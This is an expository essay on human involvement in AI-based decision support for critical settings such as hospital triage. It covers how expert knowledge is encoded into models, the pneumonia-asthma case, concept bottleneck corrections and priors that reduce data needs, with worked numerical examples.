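# Human judgement in AI-based decision support for critical applications

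## The argument for involving people, and where they enter a machine learning system

Decision support is software that gives a prediction, a ranking or a recommendation to a person who makes or approves a decision. Its uses include hospital triage, bail hearings and child welfare cases. Many current systems use machine learning, which derives rules from past cases instead of relying on a programmer to write them. An application is critical when a wrong decision can deprive someone of life, health, liberty or an essential service. Many engineers, clinicians and regulators hold that people should take part in the system itself in such applications, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk uses. Whether human involvement improves the decisions depends on what the person does.

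### What a model contributes to one decision

When a patient arrives in an emergency department with chest pain and a fever, a doctor has to decide whether to admit her or send her home. A model can estimate what share of past patients with similar records needed a hospital bed, for example 40%.

To get that number, developers start with training data, the records of earlier patients. Each record contains features, the facts used in the calculation, such as age, heart rate and laboratory values. It also contains a label, the answer the model should learn to give, which here is whether the patient needed admission. A learning algorithm searches for the pattern of features that best reproduces the labels. The resulting model applies that pattern to the new patient and outputs a prediction, usually a probability.

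Both ingredients can mislead. Hospital records show whom doctors admitted, which is not quite the same as who needed admission, so a model trained on them partly learns to imitate past doctors, including their mistakes. For features, *A Human(e) Factor in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Bezemer, de Groot and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that predicts hospital readmission. If the developers leave death among the features, it will probably be the strongest predictor, but doctors can't act on it.

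To turn the model's probability into a recommendation, someone has to choose a threshold, the value above which the model flags a patient for admission. The invented figures below show the same model at two thresholds, for 1,000 patients of whom 200 need to be admitted.

| Threshold | Need a bed, flagged | Need a bed, missed | Need no bed, flagged | Need no bed, not flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
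|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 180 | 20 | 240 | 560 | 90% | 70% |
| 0.60 | 130 | 70 | 40 | 760 | 65% | 95% |

Sensitivity is the share of patients needing a bed whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients not needing one whom it leaves unflagged. Accuracy, the share of all patients the model sorts correctly, is 74% at the lower threshold and 89% at the higher one, but the higher threshold misses 50 more sick people. A model that flagged nobody would be 80% accurate. The right threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a patient than to waste a bed. The data do not contain that information, so people have to judge it when they set the threshold, before any doctor sees the model's output.

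### Four points of entry

*Doing AI* (Meyer, 2024) describes decision support as a series of human decisions, from the choice of data sources to what an organisation does with the output. Separating four places where a person can enter the system makes it easier to judge the case for involving them.

Before training, people choose the data, features and rules that the model will use. Clinicians know that a glucose reading means little without the time of day, that an oxygen saturation of zero can come from a slipped sensor, and that "MS" stands for mitral stenosis in some notes and multiple sclerosis in others (Bezemer and colleagues). Such knowledge also matters outside medicine. *A Review on Human–AI Interaction in Machine Learning* (Maadi, Khorshidi and Aickelin, 2021) describes a project on water meters in which neural networks trained on a huge, uncleaned database predicted badly. Cleaning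 the data produced a smaller set and better predictions, and the results were best after experts had also defined what a representative reading looks like.

During training, people label cases or correct the model's attempts. In active learning, the algorithm picks the cases whose labels should improve the model most, often those where it is least certain, so experts don't have to label the easy ones. The model's performance depends on who labels the cases. Maadi and colleagues report a breast ultrasound study in which a model trained on experienced clinicians' ratings had higher sensitivity, specificity and accuracy than the same model trained on interns' ratings. Experts can also select the training cases. *Knowledge-Informed Machine Learning for Cancer Diagnosis and Prognosis* describes pathologists who picked the most representative samples from a pre-screened set and tagged them as clean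 training data.

At the level of a single case, a person sees the recommendation and follows or overrides it. The emergency doctor does this, and so does the cardiologist who double-checks an electrocardiogram machine's printout. Either doctor may have private information, meaning facts about the patient that are missing from the model's inputs, such as that the patient lives alone or looks much worse than an hour ago. The doctor's decision affects this patient's outcome but does not change the model.

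After deployment, people audit the model's past decisions, watch for a decline in performance, and retrain or withdraw the model. Bezemer and colleagues worry in particular about self-learning algorithms, which keep adapting to new patients and may change considerably without human intervention. People can monitor a model without handling individual cases. In industrial robotics, one supervisor can watch several assembly robots and step in only when something fails. Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) call this arrangement human-on-the-loop in *Let Me Take Over*.

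Writers use "human in the loop" for all of this. Methnani and colleagues suggest that "loop" came from control theory, where a system continuously measures and adjusts itself, and note that it now covers a system's whole lifecycle. The meaning shifts easily, even within their own paper. They define the human in the loop as someone who influences every decision cycle of a system in operation, but then give interactive machine learning as an example, where the expert helps while the algorithm is still learning. Maadi and colleagues distinguish the two terms, using "human-in-the-loop" for every step and "interactive machine learning" mainly for training and refinement.

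The distinction between the four places matters because evidence about one does not automatically apply to another. A labelling experiment measures how good a model becomes with a given number of labels, but not whether a tired doctor will notice a wrong recommendation. Likewise, an experiment on overrides cannot show whether the doctor's labels would have made a better model. Helping to train a system also does not necessarily make people trust it more. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) found that it made them trust the system less, and *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) found that the effect depends on how subjective the task is.

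### The argument and its missing premise

Put in order, the case for involvement runs as follows.

1. People have relevant knowledge that the data lack.
2. Supplying this knowledge reduces the amount of data that a model needs.
3. Involving people raises their acceptance of the system.
4. Therefore involving people improves decisions.

According to Maadi and colleagues, a common claim in this literature is that people can tell a model things about complicated tasks that no data set captures. *A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning* (2021) explains that this knowledge can also reduce the number of examples a model needs, because the model does not have to infer what it has already been given. This should matter most in fields such as clinical diagnosis, where examples are few. Deng, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating Machine Learning with Human Knowledge*, expect the reduction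 to be significant.

The sources are more tentative about acceptance, offering only conjectures about how people would feel. Bezemer and colleagues think that clinicians who help to identify the data and discuss the model's design may feel more in control. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* suggests that a clinician's presence may raise patients' trust, but that a poor system might instead lower their trust in the clinician.

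Statements that combine all three reasons are hard to find. Maadi and colleagues give three reasons for involving people (tasks are too complicated, models are opaque, results leave users dissatisfied), but saving data is not among them. Bauckhage, Schulz and Hecker, of the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, say that models informed by expert knowledge typically need less training data and are more transparent. Transparency is relevant to acceptance, but it does not show that users will accept a model. The clearest combined statement is in LIDS's *Interactive Machine Learning*, a page by an image-analysis group at the University of Campinas in Brazil. The group complains that leaving people out of the learning process damages specialists' understanding and confidence, aims to cut the number of labelled examples considerably, and relies on people's superior ability to abstract knowledge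 from images. However, the page describes a research programme, and it assumes the premises that a reader would want to see tested.

The reasons for involving people can also conflict. According to *An adaptive annotation approach for biomedical entity and relation recognition*, medical professionals will reject even a precise system if it cannot justify its decisions, but the simple methods that can justify them need more training data to perform as well as complex ones. Showing a system's reasoning may also increase trust while reducing the knowledge that people were supposed to add, as *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) describes.

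Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not follow. A model that needs less data may be cheaper to build, or possible where it otherwise wouldn't be, but it is not necessarily better than one with plenty of data. Acceptance makes people use the advice, which helps only if the advice is good. A doctor's knowledge improves decisions only if it changes the right ones. The argument also requires that the procedure combine the human contribution well with the model's, a premise its supporters rarely state.

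The table's figures show how this can fail. Suppose a doctor reviews the 420 patients the model flags at the 0.30 threshold. She knows things that aren't in the records, and she correctly sends home 100 of the 240 who don't need a bed, but she also sends home 30 of the 180 who do. Specificity rises from 70% to 82.5%, and sensitivity falls from 90% to 75%. If missing a sick patient does more harm than three or four unnecessary admissions, her review has made things worse. The hospital could have done better without her by applying the 0.60 threshold to a random 60% of patients and the 0.30 threshold to the rest, which gives, on average, the same sensitivity of 75% with a specificity of 85%.

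How often real combinations behave like this is an empirical question, but the missing premise clearly needs support. Meyer describes a fairly consistent finding that a person with an aid does no better than the better of the two alone. He also cites a review of clinical settings in which practitioners used the available decision support in an average of only 34.2% of the events where they could have. *Machine learning-driven cancer diagnostics with improved robustness and interpretability* recommends keeping the final decision under human control but acknowledges that the best design for the interaction remains unclear.

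### Holzinger's case for interactive machine learning

*Interactive machine learning for health informatics* (Holzinger, 2016) makes an early version of the argument for medicine. It defines interactive machine learning as algorithms that interact with agents, who may be human, and improve their learning through the interaction. It contrasts this with unsupervised learning, where the algorithm looks for groups in unlabelled data; supervised learning, where people provide the labels; and semi-supervised learning, where they label only some of the cases. In all three, the expert mostly prepares the data and checks the result. In interactive learning, the expert intervenes step by step while the algorithm learns, for example by influencing the distance measure that determines which cases count as similar. The paper's argument is therefore mainly about involving people in training.

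His main reason is that automatic methods need many examples, which do not exist for rare diseases such as CADASIL, an inherited disease that causes strokes and affects about 5 people in 100,000. People, he argues, learn patterns from relatively few samples. Doctors in particular can often diagnose reliably without being able to state the rules they use, so nobody can write those rules into the model beforehand, but interaction might help capture them. He also remarks that staff at patient admission take in the whole situation at a glance, which he attributes to knowledge transferred from earlier situations. That is a plausible description of the emergency doctor, but it concerns how she decides a single case and does not directly support involving her in training.

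He works through three problems:

- Grouping patients or genes by similarity, where the right grouping depends on the purpose. A technician sorts the cars in a showroom differently from a mother of three. In one interactive method that he cites, the user asks the algorithm to split or merge groups until the result suits her.
- Protein folding, where players of the online game Foldit helped to find structures (automatic prediction has since overtaken this example).
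- Anonymising patient records, where someone has to guess what an attacker already knows, and a person familiar with the local clinical setting is best placed to do so.

These problems are NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every instance in a manageable time as the instances grow. Holzinger claims in the abstract that human help greatly reduces their complexity. Taken literally, this is too strong, because NP-hardness is a property of the general problem and a person's hints do not change it. He later makes a weaker claim, that human experience can reduce the search and at least give results acceptable to the user. This claim is defensible, but it has to be tested for each problem.

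Holzinger writes that there was "little quantitative evidence on effectiveness and efficiency" of interactive algorithms, and practically none on how the interaction might improve them. His explanation is that automatic methods are easier to evaluate and so quicker to publish, whereas human participants are subjective, differ from one another and cannot be copied, which makes experiments slow and sometimes impossible to replicate. This may well be right, but it does not supply the missing evidence, and a benefit that nobody can replicate is a weak basis for a critical application. In his conclusion, he says the ultimate goal is algorithms that learn with no human in the loop, though he thought this out of reach in health care for the near future.

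The argument has since spread beyond the fields where there is evidence for it. *Digital Transformation in Smart Farm and Forest Operations Needs Human-Centered AI* applies it to farming and forestry in almost the same sentences, but adds the useful qualification that an expert can contribute experience and context "sometimes—not always, of course".

### What the 2026 review adds

Many studies have appeared in the ten years since Holzinger's paper. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026) synthesises 134 studies published between January 2018 and January 2026. It excludes work that used the term "human-in-the-loop" without specifying what the human did.

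Their main contribution is a classification along three dimensions: loop placement (where human authority sits), interaction granularity (how detailed the person's input is), and temporal characteristics (whether the input takes effect at once or at a later review, and how often the model changes in response). They illustrate granularity with emergency triage. A physician can accept or reject the urgency level that the model suggests, or she can edit the model's reasoning, for instance the weight it gives to a symptom. Editing gives a more detailed correction but takes more time and concentration. They give no accuracy figures for the example, so it is unclear whether the added detail is worth the extra effort. But the example does show that two hospitals could both report having a doctor in the loop, even at the same point of entry, and be doing quite different things.

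The review also compares families of methods on six dimensions: typical use, type of involvement, cost of interaction, scalability, real-time capability, and robustness to attack or changes in the data. It does not compare the quality of the resulting decisions. Lazaros and colleagues instead stress the attention that people can give over time. Active learning suits fields with little data but becomes expensive at scale. Having people check outputs afterwards is easy to deploy but does not fix a faulty model.

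The review cites mixed evidence on the missing premise. In freestyle chess tournaments, where people and computers played as teams, those with the best way of working together beat stronger players and stronger machines. But in experiments by Agudo and colleagues, people often failed to correct a system's errors even though they had the knowledge and ability to do so. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice against other evidence, and people got worse at detecting errors as they became used to a system that was usually right.

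## Putting expert knowledge into the model

The case for involving people is based on the premise that they know things that are missing from the data. A model can use that knowledge only after someone has encoded it in a form a computer can process, and some kinds of knowledge are harder to encode than others.

### Rules, patterns and intuition

Suppose a monitor shows an oxygen saturation of zero while the patient is chatting with a nurse. The nurse concludes that the sensor has slipped, because a patient with no oxygen in her blood couldn't talk. This is knowledge-based reasoning, which draws conclusions from stated rules, causes or constraints. A learning algorithm could reach the same conclusion from patterns alone, but only if its training records contained enough zero readings from patients who turned out to be fine. The nurse doesn't need such examples. She also knows that her rule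 stops applying if the patient is unconscious, whereas a learned pattern doesn't include the conditions under which it holds.

Intuition gives developers no rule to write down, as when an experienced nurse feels that a patient is about to get worse but can't say why. Holzinger saw the same difficulty with doctors' diagnoses. In *Informed Machine Learning*, von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019) define knowledge as "validated information about relations between entities in certain contexts", and point out that the more formally people express it, the more easily developers can build it into a model. People can still add their intuition through corrections that need no explanation, such as redrawing the outline of an object in an image with a few brush strokes.

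### MYCIN and the slow work of extracting rules

The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s mostly did not use learning. Specialists supplied rules, and a program applied them. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford began in the early 1970s, advised physicians on antibiotics for serious infections. It prompted the user for facts about the patient and applied the rules that matched the answers. Under one rule, an organism was probably a *Bacteroides* if it was a gram-negative rod, grew without oxygen, came from the blood and probably entered through the gut. The person who entered the rule rated its certainty at 9 out of 10, which MYCIN stored as 0.9. If another rule supported the same conclusion at 0.5, MYCIN closed half of the gap between 0.9 and 1, which raised the certainty to 0.95.

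Such rules are easy to read, but obtaining them was hard. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers, describes the process. The expert told a knowledge engineer, who translated between the expert and the program, which rule to add or change. The engineer made the change and reran old cases to check that it hadn't broken anything. If it had, the two discussed the problem and started again. Otherwise, the expert tried new cases until one went wrong, and then they repeated the process.

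The developers came to see this loop as one of the key problems in building an expert system. The engineer knew far less medicine than the expert, and the words a specialist uses to explain things to a novice are probably too loose for solving hard cases. The developers had also assumed that the rules were independent enough for an expert to write a new one without checking the others. But some experts wanted to see similar rules first, mainly to decide how certain the new one was, and sometimes they had to understand how MYCIN would combine the certainties. In the example above, 0.95 is too high if both rules rest on the same evidence. In the early years, the developers spent much of their time rewriting the program so that it could hold the new kinds of knowledge that experts kept suggesting.

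The developers built a tool, TEIRESIAS, to let specialists do more of this work themselves. They judged the experiment highly successful, but the infectious disease specialists never used the whole program routinely. In *Experience Using EMYCIN*, Bennett and Engelmore call the problem a "well-known and crucial bottleneck" and describe two later systems that also began with interviews of an expert.

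### Where knowledge can enter a learned model

Machine learning avoids the bottleneck but loses any knowledge that the training cases don't contain. Informed machine learning is meant to put that knowledge back. Von Rueden and colleagues define it as learning from both data and prior knowledge, where the prior knowledge comes from an independent source, has a formal representation, and enters the learning process explicitly. Labelling cases and choosing features don't count, because they mix the knowledge into the data preparation, where nobody can inspect it separately.

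Their survey sorts methods by where the knowledge comes from, how people represent it, and which part of the learning process it changes. Some routes are much more common than others:

| Source of knowledge | Usual representation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Science | Equations, simulation results | Water deeper in a lake is at least as dense as the water above it |
| Everyday knowledge of the world | Logic rules, graphs of related concepts, symmetries | An animal that flies and lays eggs is a bird |
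| Experts' experience | Probabilistic relations, direct feedback | A driver's age is related to how much risk he takes |

Developers can add expert knowledge to a model at four stages. They can add it to the training data, for instance by simulating cases that the records lack. They can restrict the hypothesis set, which is the range of models the algorithm can consider. They can change the learning algorithm so that it favours models that agree with the knowledge. Or they can check the trained model's predictions and discard or flag those that break a known constraint.

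Von Rueden and colleagues found more papers that used scientific knowledge than any other kind of knowledge. But a law of physics holds nearly everywhere, while a clinician's rule may hold only for the patients she usually sees. Evidence that physics improves a model of lake temperatures is therefore a fairly weak guide to whether a doctor's rules would improve a triage model.

### How the knowledge gets in

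**A penalty for breaking a rule.** A learning algorithm looks for the model with the smallest loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions miss the labels. Developers can add a second number that measures how badly the predictions break a rule:

total loss = data loss + weight × knowledge loss

(The version in von Rueden and colleagues has a further term that discourages needlessly complicated models.)

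Suppose that in a small set of records, 30 of 100 patients with low blood oxygen needed a hospital bed, compared with 36% of patients with normal oxygen. Doctors know that low oxygen doesn't make a patient healthier, so they suspect the difference is due to chance. If the data loss is the sum of squared errors, the best estimate for the low-oxygen group is 30%. Suppose the knowledge loss is the amount by which this estimate falls short of 36%, with the 36% kept fixed for simplicity. Minimising the data loss plus the weighted knowledge loss then gives an estimate of 0.30 + weight/200, up to a limit of 0.36. A weight of 4 gives 32%, and any weight of 12 or more gives 36%, because the knowledge loss is zero once the estimate reaches that level. A large enough weight therefore stops the model from predicting a lower risk for low-oxygen patients, but it doesn't supply their true risk, which might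 be 50%.

The knowledge loss depends only on the inputs and the model's predictions. Developers can therefore compute it for patients whose outcome nobody recorded.

With a **monotonicity constraint**, the developer makes the rule unbreakable. As oxygen falls, the predicted risk can rise or stay level but never go down. In a model built from decision trees, for example, the algorithm rejects any split that would give the lower-oxygen group a lower risk. This suits experts, who are often sure of an effect's direction but unsure of its size.

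In a Bayesian network, each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from one variable to another that it directly influences. Each node has a table of probabilities that depends only on the nodes pointing to it. Typically, people design the structure, and the probabilities come from data, experts or both. Experts can also specify only part of the structure, such as by ruling out an arrow or fixing the order of the variables, and leave an algorithm to find the rest.

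A doctor might draw arrows from pneumonia to fever and from pneumonia to an abnormal chest X-ray, with no arrow between fever and X-ray. In this example, 10% of her patients have pneumonia. Fever occurs in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without, and an abnormal X-ray occurs in 90% of those with it and 5% of those without. For a patient with both signs, the network multiplies the probabilities along the arrows, which gives 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.072 with pneumonia and 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.009 without. The probability that the patient has pneumonia is therefore 0.072/(0.072 + 0.009), or 89%.

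An expert who draws too few arrows makes the model overconfident. The missing arrow between fever and an abnormal X-ray means that, among patients without pneumonia, the two coincide only by chance, in 1% of them. If tuberculosis, which can cause both, raised that figure to 3%, the correct probability of pneumonia would be 73%.

With ripple-down rules, a method from the late 1980s, an expert corrects the system case by case while it is in use, rather than being interviewed in advance. The system starts with very few rules. When it gets a case wrong, the expert gives the right conclusion and names a fact that distinguishes this case from the one for which the faulty rule was written. The system then adds a new rule as an exception to the faulty one.

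Suppose the first rule is to admit anyone with low blood oxygen. A man arrives who feels as well as usual but has a lung disease that keeps his oxygen permanently low. The doctor adds an exception for patients at their usual level. Later, another such patient arrives with a fever, and she adds an exception to the exception. Each new rule applies only where its parent rule applied, so it can't change conclusions elsewhere, which removes most of the checking that slowed down MYCIN. Experts also tend to find it easier to say why two patients differ than to state a general rule. But the system improves only when somebody notices a mistake, and experts may have to add the same exception in several places.

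### The pneumonia model and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount what happened. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one data set they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each feature. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5.)

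Other researchers on the project were training a model made of readable rules. One rule it produced was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying.

According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana's own account of the episode, anyone could question this rule without medical training, but the team needed doctors to explain it. At the next project meeting, the doctors said they considered asthma a serious risk factor, but that the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma who came in with pneumonia usually went directly into intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population.

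The records therefore showed how patients with asthma do with their usual care, but the hospitals wanted to know who could safely go without it. A model trained on the records would have recommended sending home patients with asthma who were surviving because they were kept in hospital.

The team could have corrected the neural network's error about asthma, for instance by removing the feature or retraining without those patients. They dropped the network because they couldn't see what else it had learned. It might, for example, have classed pregnant women as safe to send home because they too had received aggressive treatment. The logistic regression had also wrongly learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could find the weight for asthma and change it from negative to zero or positive, so they chose that model even though it was less accurate.

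Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets, which covered 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died. They trained a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, which computes a risk score by adding a baseline, one contribution for each feature, and contributions for a few pairs of features. Each contribution is a separate graph that an expert can inspect, delete or redraw. The model's AUC on this data set was 0.857, slightly above logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), so the readable model was no less accurate than either here.

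The new model had learned the asthma pattern again. Its scores are log odds. In an invented example with a baseline of −2.2, a risk of about 10%, an asthma contribution of −0.5 would give an otherwise average patient with asthma a predicted risk of 6%. Deleting the asthma graph would return the prediction to 10%, and redrawing the graph at +0.5 would raise it to 15%. The doctors know the direction of the correction much better than its size. Nobody can estimate the right value from the records, because they contain few patients with asthma who went without intensive treatment, and withholding treatment to find out would be unethical.

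Test accuracy doesn't help in judging a repair either. The test patients had received the same intensive treatment as the training patients, so a correct repair would probably lower the AUC. Caruana and colleagues give no accuracy figure for a repaired model and did not test one on patients. Their case does establish that a model can be accurate on every available record and still be dangerous, and that clinicians can sometimes see why.

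Whether the model needs repair depends on its purpose. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, regards the unedited model as correct for a health insurer, which wants to know how patients fare under normal care. He also uses a monotonicity constraint to remove an apparent drop in risk above age 100, where the data contain very few patients.

In the graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk. The 2015 paper treats these patterns as probable repeats of the asthma problem but recommends further investigation before anyone edits them. The heart rate graph had no patients with a recorded rate between 40 and 120, because the staff had apparently treated everyone in that range as normal and the database stored normal as zero. Someone who knew how the staff filled in the forms could have told the developers this at the start.

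### Correcting a trained model

The asthma repair worked because each feature had its own graph. In a neural network that processes images, no single weight represents asthma or a bone spur, so an expert needs another way to put knowledge into the model.

One option is to correct the model's explanations. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, tried this on sugar beet leaves, some of which they had infected with a leaf-spot fungus. They cut discs from the leaves, placed them on agar (a nutrient jelly), and photographed them with a hyperspectral camera, which records many more wavelengths than an ordinary camera. A neural network then distinguished healthy from infected discs with a balanced accuracy of 99% (the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which guessing gives 50%).

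That was suspiciously good, since only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. The researchers used a method that highlights the image regions that most affect a prediction, and found that for infected samples the network was relying on the agar, which reflected light differently under infected leaves. The network would have been useless in a field, where there is no agar.

Plant physiologists who looked at the highlighted images decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. The researchers turned this judgement into masks that marked the leaf tissue in each image. They then retrained the network with a penalty of the kind described above, where the knowledge loss measured how strongly the prediction depended on anything outside the leaf. They also replaced the background in the test images with neutral values to find out how well the network could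 perform without the agar.

| Test images | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperspectral, original background | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, background set to the average of non-leaf areas | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, background set to the average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |
| Ordinary colour photographs, original background | 89% | 87% |

Feedback lowered accuracy on the original images but raised it where the shortcut no longer worked, so a team that looked only at the usual test score would have rejected the better model. With the ordinary photographs, though, none of the settings the researchers tried made the network ignore the background completely.

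The design is weaker than "expert in the loop" suggests, because the experts made one general judgement and the researchers simulated the rest of the interaction from it. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes faithful explanations and correct feedback, and that scientists don't always know the right reasons. They also leave open how many corrections a user would have to make in a problem where the wrong reason differs from image to image.

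The other option is to build the network so that experts can correct its intermediate conclusions. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) does this for knee X-rays. Its network first predicts ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and then grades the severity of arthritis from those ten values alone, whereas a standard network predicts the grade directly from the image. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can correct that value and the network recomputes the grade.

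On 36,369 data points graded from 0 to 3, the typical error (root mean square error) was between 0.418 and 0.435, depending on the training method, compared with 0.441 for a standard network. Making the model predict through the concepts therefore did not increase the error. Correcting just two concepts per image reduced it to about 0.3.

However, Koh and colleagues simulated the radiologist's corrections by taking the true concept values from the data set, and they always corrected the same concepts first. They say the result only hints that a radiologist with such a model might beat either alone, and that a firm answer would need studies with people. The task is also somewhat circular, because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade. Anyone who enters the correct values has already given the model much of the answer. Corrections should help less in tasks where the concepts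 only loosely determine the outcome.

Corrections can even make the model less accurate. In one version, the researchers trained both stages together and gave the concepts very little weight. The "bone spur" value then no longer tracked bone spurs closely, and replacing it with the correct value slightly increased the error. A radiologist using such a model would see a familiar label and have no way of knowing that the value was unreliable.

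Recent results are mixed. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) repeated the simulated correction on cancer images and found that the AUC for diagnosis rose by 0.139 for lung nodules but only 0.034 for calcifications and 0.011 for masses. These gains are best cases, because the experiment assumed that the person already knew which of the model's concepts were wrong. The paper leaves tests with radiologists to future work. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) used 525 ovarian ultrasound samples from the Mayo Clinic, 361 of them for training. Adding a layer of concepts preserved the original model's accuracy, and further training after the interventions improved the AUC only marginally.

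*Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that correcting concepts on images from new hospitals does not consistently improve performance. A doctor's corrections ought to be most useful there, since a model makes more mistakes on images unlike those it learned from. The inconsistency may be partly because people have time for only a few corrections. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) notes that the value of an intervention depends on which concepts and cases people attend to, and its experiments direct them to the concepts most likely to change the prediction.

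In *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026), two board-certified radiologists agreed that the regions the model highlighted in test images matched the intended medical concepts. That is reassuring about the concepts, but the radiologists were checking the model, not correcting it. The paper's interventions set high-scoring concepts to zero, which made the diagnoses worse. This shows that the model depends on its concepts, but not whether a busy radiologist's corrections would help.

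### What if the experts are wrong?

The discussion so far has assumed that the expert is right, but experts often disagree, and then somebody has to choose whose knowledge goes into the model. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) had eight specialists judge the treatments that MYCIN and nine human prescribers chose for ten cases of meningitis. MYCIN received an acceptability rating of 65%. The other 35% cannot simply be counted as error, because the standard was itself a matter of opinion. After an earlier evaluation, MYCIN's developers had wondered whether differences between specialists meant that no prescriber could score above about 75%.

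Leaving rules out doesn't remove the disagreement, however, because experts also provide the labels. In the knee study, most of the concept values came from a single radiologist rather than a consensus. Writing the knowledge down doesn't settle who is right, but there is a good case for it because colleagues can see a written rule and object to it. Where the dispute is about a number, developers can also enter a range of plausible values instead of one.

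Experts who agree can still be wrong. In the pneumonia project, medical experts carefully divided each continuous measurement into clinically meaningful ranges, including ten for age alone. When Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on these ranges instead of the raw values, the AUC fell by about 0.01. The loss is small, but it comes from directly comparing the experts' ranges with what the algorithm found by itself.

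When an expert's rule conflicts with the data, accuracy on that same data can't show which is wrong. Developers can test some expert knowledge, such as age bands, against the data and keep what helps. For asthma, this test would have led them to reject the doctors' knowledge, which was correct even though the records contradicted it.

The doctors were credible because they explained why the records showed the opposite of their claim that asthma is dangerous. Their explanation can be checked, for example by looking for unusually many intensive care admissions among patients with asthma. A rule that comes with an explanation of the contrary evidence deserves much more weight than one backed only by seniority.

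A constraint can also make an error permanent. In the pneumonia model, risk was much higher above 40.5°C and somewhat higher below 36°C. A developer who reasoned that fever is dangerous, and so required risk to rise with temperature, would have hidden the danger to cold patients, and no amount of further data would have revealed it. With a penalty, more data can gradually correct a mistaken rule. In the blood oxygen example, a weight of 12 raised the estimate from 30% to 36%. If the low-oxygen group had 1,000 patients instead of 100, and 300 of them needed a bed, the same weight would raise the estimate only to 30.6%.

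That flexibility helps when there is too little data, but it is a weakness when the data are biased. More records from hospitals that rush patients with asthma into intensive care, for example, would gradually weaken the effect of a correct rule. The choice between a penalty and a fixed constraint should therefore depend on why the developer distrusts the data. A penalty is suitable when data are scarce, but a known distortion, like the agar under the leaves, requires a constraint that more of the same data can't undo.

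A newer objection is that experts may no longer be needed for much of this. Large language models now hold a great deal of textbook knowledge, and a developer can get the risk factors for pneumonia from one more quickly than from a doctor. Collecting such knowledge is probably much less of a bottleneck than it was for MYCIN's developers. Any textbook covers the danger of asthma in a patient with pneumonia, for example. Even much simpler software can collect written knowledge. *Beyond Explanation* obtained the true values of ten concepts for a set of chest X-rays by matching phrases in the radiologists' reports.

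But some of the most useful knowledge in these cases was never in a textbook. PUFF, a 1970s expert system for interpreting lung function tests, used 55 rules that engineers had worked out with one physiologist. According to its developers, no medical textbook recorded them. Other examples are local facts, such as the database that stored normal heart rates as zero and the agar that changed under infected leaves. A doctor's knowledge of a particular patient is different, because no general rule contains it. A language model may attribute the asthma pattern to treatment, especially now that the case is well known, but only someone who knows how a given hospital treats its patients can say whether that explanation is true there.

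## How much data human knowledge can save

The second premise in the case for involving people is that their knowledge reduces the amount of data a model needs. "Less data" can mean fewer examples, fewer labels or less expert time, and a method that saves one may not save the others.

A hospital that wants to predict complications after a new operation needs no extra labelling, because staff record complications anyway, but it has to wait for patients. A hospital with a million old X-rays has plenty of examples but few radiologists with time to label them. A radiologist may take seconds to say whether a scan shows a tumour, but much longer to outline the tumour slice by slice. A method that halves the number of labels therefore saves no time if the labels it picks take twice as long.

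### Starting from an expert's estimate

The most direct way to reduce the number of examples needed is to start from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what someone believes about a quantity before seeing the new data. Suppose a surgeon believes that 10% of patients have complications after an operation, and is as confident as if she had followed 50 patients. Statisticians write this belief as Beta(5,45), which treats it like observations of 5 patients with complications and 45 without. To update it, they add the new patients to these counts. If 4 of the next 20 patients have complications, the estimate becomes (5 + 4)/(50 + 20) = 9/70, or about 13%, whereas the new patients alone would give 20%.

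If the true rate is 10%, her prior belief and the 20 patients together give an estimate as precise as 245 patients would give without the prior. But if the true rate is 25%, for instance because this hospital treats sicker people, the prior makes the estimate too low. The hospital would need about 325 patients before the expected estimate came within two percentage points of the true rate, since (5 + 0.25 × 325)/(50 + 325) = 23%.

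The damage depends on how much weight the belief gets. The table compares using no prior with giving the 10% belief the weight of 10 patients or, as before, 50. The typical error is the root mean square error over many possible groups of 20 patients.

| Weight of the 10% belief | Estimate after 4 events in 20 | Typical error if the true rate is 10% | Typical error if the true rate is 25% | Patients needed to come within two points of 25%, on average |
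|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 6.7 points | 9.7 points | No minimum |
| 10 patients | 17% | 4.5 points | 8.2 points | 65 |
| 50 patients | 13% | 1.9 points | 11.1 points | 325 |

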